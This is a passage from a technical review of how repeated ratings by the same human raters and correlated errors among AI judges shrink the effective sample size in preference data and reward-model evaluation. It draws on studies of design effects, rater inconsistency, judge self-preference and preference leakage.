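Here β is the average tendency, uᵢ is the story pair's deviation from it, and vₐ is the reader's deviation. Across the 18 fits, the median variance was 0.38 for readers and 0.28 for pairs. Reader variance was larger than pair variance in 12 fits. These were 10 of the 12 that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and 2 of the 6 that compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The estimates are rough, and in six fits the estimated pair variance was exactly zero, more likely because the sample was small than because the pairs were identical.

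A variance of 0.38 means that if the average reader is evenly split, a reader one standard deviation above the average chooses the reasoning model about 65% of the time. This variance corresponds to an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.07 to 0.08 in the choices themselves. With 50 judgments per rater, as in the running example, the design effect would be about 4.7 instead of 3.45, and 1,000 judgments would be equivalent to about 210 independent ones.

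The readers also differed in their overall preferences. One chose the reasoning model in 36.7% of the 60 pairs and another in 80%, a gap of 43 points. If all seven had the same underlying preference, chance would typically produce a gap of about 17 points between the highest and lowest.

The effect on the error bars is large. The table compares the reported intervals for overall preference with intervals calculated as if the 140 choices were independent.

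| Match-up | Chose the reasoning model | Naive 95% interval | Interval with reader and pair effects | Variance between pairs | Variance between readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 vs. V3 | 42.9% | 35–51% | 27–58% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) vs. GPT-4o | 60.0% | 52–68% | 43–78% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) vs. GPT-4o | 62.9% | 55–71% | 46–81% | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Both GPT-5 results look significant in the naive calculation, but not in the regression that allows for differences between readers. Resampling only the story pairs does not reveal this problem, because every resample contains the same seven readers. GPT-5 was therefore ahead in at least 99.9% of those resamples.

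Of the 18 results, 10 had a 95% interval that excluded 50% when the researchers resampled pairs. Only 5 did when they resampled readers, and 5 did in the regression. Even 5 may be too many, because the intervals do not include the corrections for few raters described earlier, which matter with only seven readers. The researchers also did not adjust for testing 18 results. If there were no real preferences, about one of the 18 would be significant by chance.

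They report that leaving out any one reader changes the reasoning models' overall share by at most 4.1 points, and conclude that no individual drives the results. But that share was 55.2%, only 5.2 points above an even split, and it would be 51.1% without the reader who chose the reasoning models 80% of the time.

Choices cluster by reader when each reader's own choices resemble each other. Low agreement between readers is not enough to show this. Two readers agreed on 53.9% of choices on average, barely more than chance, but people who flipped a coin for every choice would agree about as rarely, and their choices would have no intraclass correlation.

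The regression detects only a reader's general preference for or against the reasoning model. Readers also gave different weights to the five qualities when choosing the better story overall. A reader who cares mainly about engagement may choose the reasoning model in half the pairs and the other model in the rest, always for the same reason. The regression treats that consistent taste as noise, so its variance between readers understates how much the choices depend on the reader. The seven readers were also fairly similar, since the researchers selected them from 70 applicants in the English and psychology departments of one university.

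### Raters who contradict themselves

Some disagreement between raters comes from individuals scoring inconsistently rather than from stable differences between them. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts and responses that the same person had scored. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 19.9% of these pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

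Random inconsistency increases the variance within raters and so lowers the intraclass correlation. It also limits how accurate a personalised reward model can be. If a person repeats her own choice only 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her tastes can predict at most 80% to 89% of her choices, depending on how the inconsistency is distributed across comparisons. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for disagreement between raters, but applied to one person.

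The data also show when the choice between weighting judgments and weighting raters matters. Ghafouri and colleagues report both the share of all pairs that were inconsistent and the share for the median annotator:

| Dataset | Inconsistent share of all pairs | Share for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 35.7% | 36.7% |

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, about 100 annotators each rated nearly all of the same seven pairs of prompts, so everyone contributed about equally, and the two figures are only a point apart. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, and some probably repeated themselves much more than others. Someone who scores the same exchange ten times creates 45 pairs, so a few consistent people could dominate the pooled figure.

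The PluriHarms percentages overstate inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half the gap, or 6.6 points. They also found that filtering changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

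The scale could explain part of this link. Someone who rates nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Filtering by consistency might then remove raters with moderate opinions as well as careless raters.

### Keeping track of raters when resampling

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when analysts ignore that the same people rate many items. The datasets it uses identify each rater across items. They include DICES, in which all 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and a collection of 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, in which the same few people rated each batch of 20 comments.

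They compared three ways of resampling:

1. Draw items, then draw one set of raters and use their ratings for all the items. This keeps each person's ratings together and suits DICES.
2. Draw items, then draw raters separately for each item. This treats the ratings of different items as unrelated, even if the same person gave them.
3. Draw batches, then draw items and raters within each batch. This keeps a person's ratings together within a batch and suits the toxicity data.

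To see how much data a significance test needs, Pandita and colleagues simulated two models whose ranking they knew. The better model's outputs were resampled human ratings. The worse model's outputs were produced the same way, but with 30% of the ratings changed at random. They then tested whether the better model matched another set of human ratings, resampled from the same data, more closely than the worse model did, using up to 50,000 ratings and up to 100 ratings per item.

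The table gives the smallest budget at which the test reached p < 0.05, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Dataset and metric | Raters drawn separately for each item | Raters kept together |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy of the majority label | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.019 | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.045 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.020 | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item, p = 0.032 |
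| DICES, precision | 50,000 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.036 | not reached |
| Toxicity, accuracy of the majority label | 500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.035 | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.009 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per item, p = 0.011 | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item, p = 0.034 |

Treating a person's ratings as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. This effect was larger when the worse model had only 20% of its ratings changed. In that case, the difference in majority-label accuracy on DICES became significant at 25,000 ratings when raters were drawn separately for each item, but was not significant even at 50,000 when the same raters were kept across items.

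The increase from 40 to 100 ratings per item comes from keeping each rater's ratings together in the analysis. If 40 people rate all 25 items, their individual tendencies affect every item. Drawing new raters for each item treats the ratings as if they came from up to 1,000 different people, so those tendencies seem to average out. When the analysis keeps raters together, it can average over more people only if more people rate each item.

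The exact numbers are less informative. Forty and 100 are the best of the values tested, not minimum requirements, and 100 was the largest tested, so the best number could be higher. The budgets also increased in large steps, so the fivefold increase from 500 to 2,500 could reflect a true increase of anywhere from 2 to 10 times. In the toxicity data, only about five people rated each comment, so a resample with 20 ratings per comment repeats each person about four times and provides no evidence about what 20 different people would add.

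DICES and the toxicity data contain ratings of single texts rather than choices between two responses. They show that ignoring raters can distort a test, but the size of the distortion may differ for preference data.

### More prompts or more ratings per prompt

Researchers disagree on whether to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more items or to collect more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings from distributions fitted to real datasets. They found that five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common metrics, and that with a fixed total, collecting as many as 100 per item could make results more reproducible. They contrast their advice with a 2014 paper by Lin and colleagues, who recommend collecting one rating each for more items, at least for training data.

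The two sides want to estimate different things. Lin and colleagues consider variation between items more important than variation between responses to one item, which makes sense for training because a model can combine information from many similar items. Homan and colleagues want a comparison of two models to give the same result when repeated with new items and new ratings. One of their main metrics is the distance between a model's average response to an item and the average human rating.

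That distance is hard to measure with one rating per item. Suppose 70% of people find a certain kind of reply acceptable. One model correctly predicts 70%, and another predicts 100%. The table gives the average distance between each prediction and the observed share.

| Ratings per item | Model that predicts 70% | Model that predicts 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

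With one rating per item, the wrong model appears better, and collecting more items would make the wrong result more certain. Log loss ranks the models correctly even with one rating per item, since the expected loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 70% and 0.93 for a prediction of 95%. A developer who scores a reward model on individual choices by log loss can therefore collect one rating per prompt, unless she also wants to measure how often people agree.

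Pandita and colleagues' results also depend on the metric. In the toxicity data, when raters were kept together within batches, one rating per comment was best for majority-label accuracy, precision and recall, but 20 were best for mean absolute error.

The same number of prompts and ratings can come from a few raters or many. Homan and colleagues treat the ratings of each item as an anonymous sample, so their simulations leave out the variance that arises when one person rates many items. The next table includes this variance for mean accuracy. Each row has 1,000 judgments, with 5% of the variance between raters and 10% between prompts, as in the earlier example of raters who share prompts.

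| Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Raters | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

With 1,000 judgments, using more prompts makes the estimate of mean accuracy more precise until every judgment has its own prompt. After that, the estimate becomes more precise only if the judgments are divided among more raters.

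### A bias that all raters share

Hiring more raters averages out their individual differences, but not a tendency they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material and stressful working conditions could give raters a shared preference for responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model with a reward model fitted to human preferences.)

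In their model, a fraction f of the judgments come from raters in a state that raises the probability of choosing the more comforting response by δ, so the average probability rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. The increase is the same for any number of raters, whether or not their judgments are independent.

Correlation between raters affects only how precisely a researcher can measure the average. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 workers in groups of 200 give one judgment each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 judgments measure the average about as precisely as 48 independent judgments would. If all 1,000 worked under the same conditions in one group, their judgments would be equivalent to about 10 independent ones.

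A researcher who hires raters from one vendor cannot detect this loss of precision, because clustered standard errors reflect only differences between the raters in the sample. Suppose a reward model's accuracy varies between vendors with a standard deviation of 3 points because the vendors differ in working conditions and instructions. With 1,000 raters from one vendor and 50 judgments each, the clustered standard error in the running example would be 0.4 points. The standard error would still be about 3 points if the researcher used the result to estimate accuracy for raters at other vendors. Hiring the same number of raters, split evenly among four vendors, would reduce it to about 1.5 points.

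A test on held-out raters does not reveal the bias if those raters work under the same conditions, just as it does not reveal the effect of the instructions that InstructGPT's labelers shared. Training a language model with a reward model that has learned the bias can magnify it. A shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the score difference between two responses. In the idealised formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, this multiplies the odds of generating the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original language model. With λ at 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

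All the values in these calculations are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, not evidence that the shift exists. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that little direct evidence exists about people who compare responses.

They also state that the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators "has not been directly measured". The other studies described here are consistent with this, although they provide some relevant evidence. The story comparisons provide an estimate for repeated choices by one person, but the readers were students rather than RLHF annotators. Pandita and colleagues had the data to calculate intraclass correlations for safety ratings but report p-values and budgets instead. Lee clustered by prompt. None of these studies estimated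 the correlation between different people who work for the same vendor, which is the quantity in the example with groups of 200.

A developer could measure that correlation by randomly assigning the same comparisons to raters at several vendors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would also use rater identifiers and timestamps to look for preferences that drift during a working session, or that change for many raters at once after an increase in distressing prompts. They would consider their hypothesis weaker if preferences stayed stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

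## Dependence among AI judges used as raters

Human raters are expensive, so developers often have a language model choose between responses instead. An AI judge can label thousands of comparisons in a day, but all those labels come from one rater. Adding more judges helps less than adding more people, because AI judges form clusters of their own. Repeated answers from one model resemble each other, and so do answers from models of one family, which share a developer and often much of their training data. A judge may also favour systems trained on its own outputs or those of a related model. The reward models that Barreto and colleagues used in place of people also tended to agree.

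### Agreement and correlated errors

A panel of AI judges loses value when its members tend to be wrong on the same comparisons. Agreement does no harm when it arises because the judges are usually right. To measure shared errors, a researcher checks each judgment against a trusted answer, scores it 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and calculates the correlation between the judges' scores.

Suppose two judges are each right on 80 of 100 comparisons. If their errors are independent, they are both right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so they agree on about 68 and are right on 94% of those. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are both right on 72 and both wrong on 12. They then agree more often, on 84 comparisons, but are right on only 86% of those, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

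The same thing happens with majority voting. The next table compares two panels in which every judge is 80% accurate. In one panel, all errors are independent. In the other, every judge is wrong on the same 10% of comparisons, perhaps because a false answer sounds thorough, and each judge errs independently with probability 1/9 on the rest.

| Judges | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, shared blind spot |
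|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| unlimited | 100% | 90.0% |

The error correlation in the second panel is 0.44. Applying the design-effect formula to judges instead of judgments gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two effective votes from nine judges. When all nine agree, they are wrong 24% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong in about one of every 262,000 unanimous votes.

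The number of effective votes does not measure accuracy. Nine judges that each chose by coin flip would have nine effective votes but be right only half the time.

### A panel from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this loss for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tasks use everyday sentences that 100 people had labelled. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. In the fourth task, RewardBench, it picks the better of two responses, and each item has a fixed correct answer. Kohli used 1,000 items from each task.

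| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The effective votes in the table come from the design-effect formula, which uses the average correlation across all 36 pairs of judges. Kohli also calculated a version that allows the correlations to differ, dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. This eigenvalue is 1 if all errors are independent and 9 if all judges make identical errors. For MNLI it is 4.17, which gives 2.16 effective votes, almost the same as the design-effect formula gives.

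Kohli estimated how often each judge gave each label for each correct answer, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. He then simulated nine independent votes at those rates to predict how accurate a panel of independent judges would be. The actual panel was 7 to 22 percentage points less accurate than predicted. Human disagreement is only a rough measure of difficulty, but even with ten levels of disagreement instead of three, at least two thirds of the gap remained on every dataset.

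The reference answers also contribute to the shared errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the label counted as correct. This does not explain the shared errors on RewardBench, whose answers do not depend on a close vote. RewardBench still had the lowest effective number of votes of the four.

More judges or better voting rules helped little. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on MNLI, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would provide 2.56. The most reliable voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.46. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task, although Kohli identified it from the same items used for the comparison, which slightly overstates its performance.

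Ten human labels per item amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks. Part of the humans' advantage may come from carelessness, since different people's random mistakes are unrelated and lower the correlation between their labels. Kohli also warns that all four tasks are classification or binary choice, and that judges may be more or less dependent on each other when evaluating long texts or code.

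### Stronger judges and more varied panels

More accurate judges still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 RewardBench comparisons. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.18 on the same comparisons.

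Mislabelled reference answers could account for part of this difference. Suppose 3% of the reference labels are wrong, and several judges are truly 95% accurate with independent errors. They would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33, because most of the judges would be marked wrong on the same mislabelled items. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the weaker judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels affect the correlation less.

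Combining strong and weak judges increases the effective number of votes but does not necessarily make the verdict more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six stronger ones, effective votes on RewardBench rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three recent models alone reached 93.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another preference dataset, the mixed panel was the most accurate panel tested, at 71.3%.

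The evidence on model families is mixed as well. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated only slightly more within families (0.44) than across them (0.39) on MNLI, but the panel had just two same-family pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation was lower within families than across them on RewardBench, but higher on UltraFeedback. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labelling for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations had about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel did better than any single judge. Adding a judge from a new family therefore tends to help more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel, but judges from different families can still make correlated errors.

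Ignoring the dependence among judges can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 comparisons, each with votes from ten judges, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses. In one category of RewardBench, the result was significant in 79% of draws when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they first averaged the ten votes on each comparison and tested the 100 averages.

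### Ten answers from one judge

A cheap alternative to a panel is to ask one model the same question several times and take the majority answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so the answers can differ. The vote removes some of this randomness but cannot correct an error that the model makes nearly every time.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models. Each model decided whether 250 responses to reasoning questions matched their reference answers, judging each response ten times under each of three prompts. Human labels supplied the correct verdicts. They calculated the intraclass correlation between repeated judgments of the same item separately for correct and incorrect responses, so that a judge's ability to tell them apart did not count as dependence.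 On the 150 items from VerifyBench, where about half the responses were correct, this correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

The next table covers three of the models under the benchmark's standard prompt. The accuracies follow from the published error rates, and the values for an unlimited number of ratings assume that the correlation stays the same.

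| Judge | Intraclass correlation | Effective ratings from 10 | Effective ratings from an unlimited number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 78% |
| gemma-4-26B | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 95% |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 55% |

The two Gemma models were almost equally consistent, but one was nearly always right and the other was barely better than chance. Checking whether a model's verdicts are correct therefore requires comparing them with trusted labels, because repeating them measures only consistency.

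The usual binomial model assumes that a judge's repeated ratings of a response are independent and that every incorrect response has the same probability of acceptance. If a judge accepts some incorrect responses ten times out of ten and always rejects others, the model tends to classify the accepted ones as correct, so it underestimates the error rate. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, its 95% interval for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

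Zhang and Martinez replace the binomial with a beta-binomial model, in which each response has its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution. One extra parameter, the intraclass correlation, describes how much these probabilities vary. The intervals became about twelve times as wide on VerifyBench and contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 cases. On the harder companion dataset, they contained it in only 12 of 21, mostly because some judges accepted incorrect responses at least as often as correct ones, which repeated judgments cannot reveal without human labels.

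In the study's simulation, a single rating was about 86% accurate. The majority vote of ten ratings was 99.6% accurate when the ratings were independent, 88.5% at an intraclass correlation of 0.5, and no better than a single rating at 0.9. The exact correlations may differ for matters of taste or for other models, since the study covered one kind of task and one sampling setting. A developer can measure them by repeating a small sample of judgments before paying for ten labels on every comparison.

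### Strictness and prompt design

AI judges can also share a bias in how strictly they apply a standard. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine language models with human raters of hateful comments, using a Rasch model, which works much like the Bradley-Terry model. The log odds of choosing one rating rather than the next lower one equal the comment's hatefulness, minus the difficulty of the survey question, the rater's threshold and a term for the step on the scale. All nine language models had lower thresholds than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. Across a larger set of 33 language models, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (correlation 0.52).

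A judge's constant threshold doesn't affect how it compares two responses, because a strict judge marks both down equally, but strictness towards a particular feature does affect the comparison if only one response has that feature. Sachdeva and Boudol found many such interactions between judges and features. For example, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall thresholds predicted.

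AI judges' ratings also vary with the prompt. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 reasonable task designs. The designs differed in whether the model labelled offensive language and hate speech together or separately, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and whether it stated its confidence. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, median agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs, 0.76 between designs and 0.54 with the human majority.

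The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of ±1.7 points. Adding variation between runs widened it to ±1.8, variation between designs to ±11.4, and variation between models to ±17.7. Reiter and colleagues report the increase from ±1.7 to ±17.7 as a design effect of 110.6, but that figure depends on the number of tweets. With 300 tweets, sampling error would be larger and the design effect would be only about 12, although the models would disagree just as much.

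Pairwise judgments don't require a threshold but introduce an order effect. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight judges saw every pair of responses in both orders and reversed their verdict 55% of the time. They chose the response shown first in 78% of presentations. If a developer always shows one system's response first, all the judges will tend to favour that system. Presenting both orders removes this advantage, but the two verdicts still count as one judgment.

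### Judges related to the systems they judge

A judge from the same family as one of the competing systems may favour that system even if it has never seen the responses. Awuni and colleagues separated this preference from response quality by comparing how different judges treated the same responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was 16 points higher than its support for other families, but much of that gap came from Qwen's better responses.

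The lift was positive for all four families and averaged 6.7 points. It remained after controlling for the consensus of two human annotators on a subset of comparisons. Results were less uniform in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8 points.

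Training data can link models from different families. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a smaller student model on each set of answers. The same three large models then judged the students against one another.

Their leakage score is the win rate a judge gives its own student, minus the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, divided by that average. The score is averaged over both students. If the two students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student about 38%.

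| Relationship between judge and data generator | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These results are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even when each judge had trained its own student, so leakage depends on the pair of models. Leakage grew with the share of synthetic training data, with no safe threshold. The score fell to 5.2% when the large models supplied only preference labels for training the students, not answers to imitate.

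The judges could not reliably recognise their students' responses, so asking them about a possible conflict of interest would not help. A small classifier correctly identified which student wrote 82% of the responses. Rewriting the responses to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, which suggests that the judges reacted partly to familiar style. The same pattern may extend to models that process images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour successors that inherited parts of its training data and methods.

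### Validating on AI judges

If a reward model learns from AI labels, it should be tested with judges from other model families. All models in a family should go into the same fold, along with their prompt variants and repeated answers. A model trained on another's outputs should go into the same fold as that model, but developers often do not disclose enough about training data to identify these links.

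Holding out a family is still not enough when all families share an error. In the earlier example, every judge was wrong on the same 10% of comparisons, their shared blind spot, and right on eight ninths of the rest. Suppose one reward model has learned the blind spot but is otherwise perfect, and another is perfect everywhere. When tested on a new judge with the same blind spot, the flawed model agrees with 90% of the labels and the perfect one with only 80%. The test would therefore select the wrong model, and adding more AI judges with that blind spot would make the result look more certain.

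The test set therefore needs human labels, preferably from many people who had no part in training. These labels can also be used to check the AI judges. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 to 300 items with trusted answers, so checking a panel requires far fewer human labels than replacing it with human raters. Li and colleagues used separate data to adjust the judges' scores, which reduced a measure of the judges' bias towards related models from 17.8 to 7.3.

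As with human raters, whether the error bar should include variation between judges depends on the claim. Kohli's nine judges had a mean accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI. Treating all 9,000 judgments as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points. For a claim about these nine judges on new items, clustering by item is appropriate and raises the standard error to about 1.0 points. For a claim about judges in general, two-way clustering by item and judge gives about 1.2 points, but this treats nine well-known models as a random sample of all possible judges. If the model families differ systematically, the analyst should resample the seven families instead. Kohli resampled only items, so the published intervals apply only to these judges, and a panel of other models could have a different number of effective votes.
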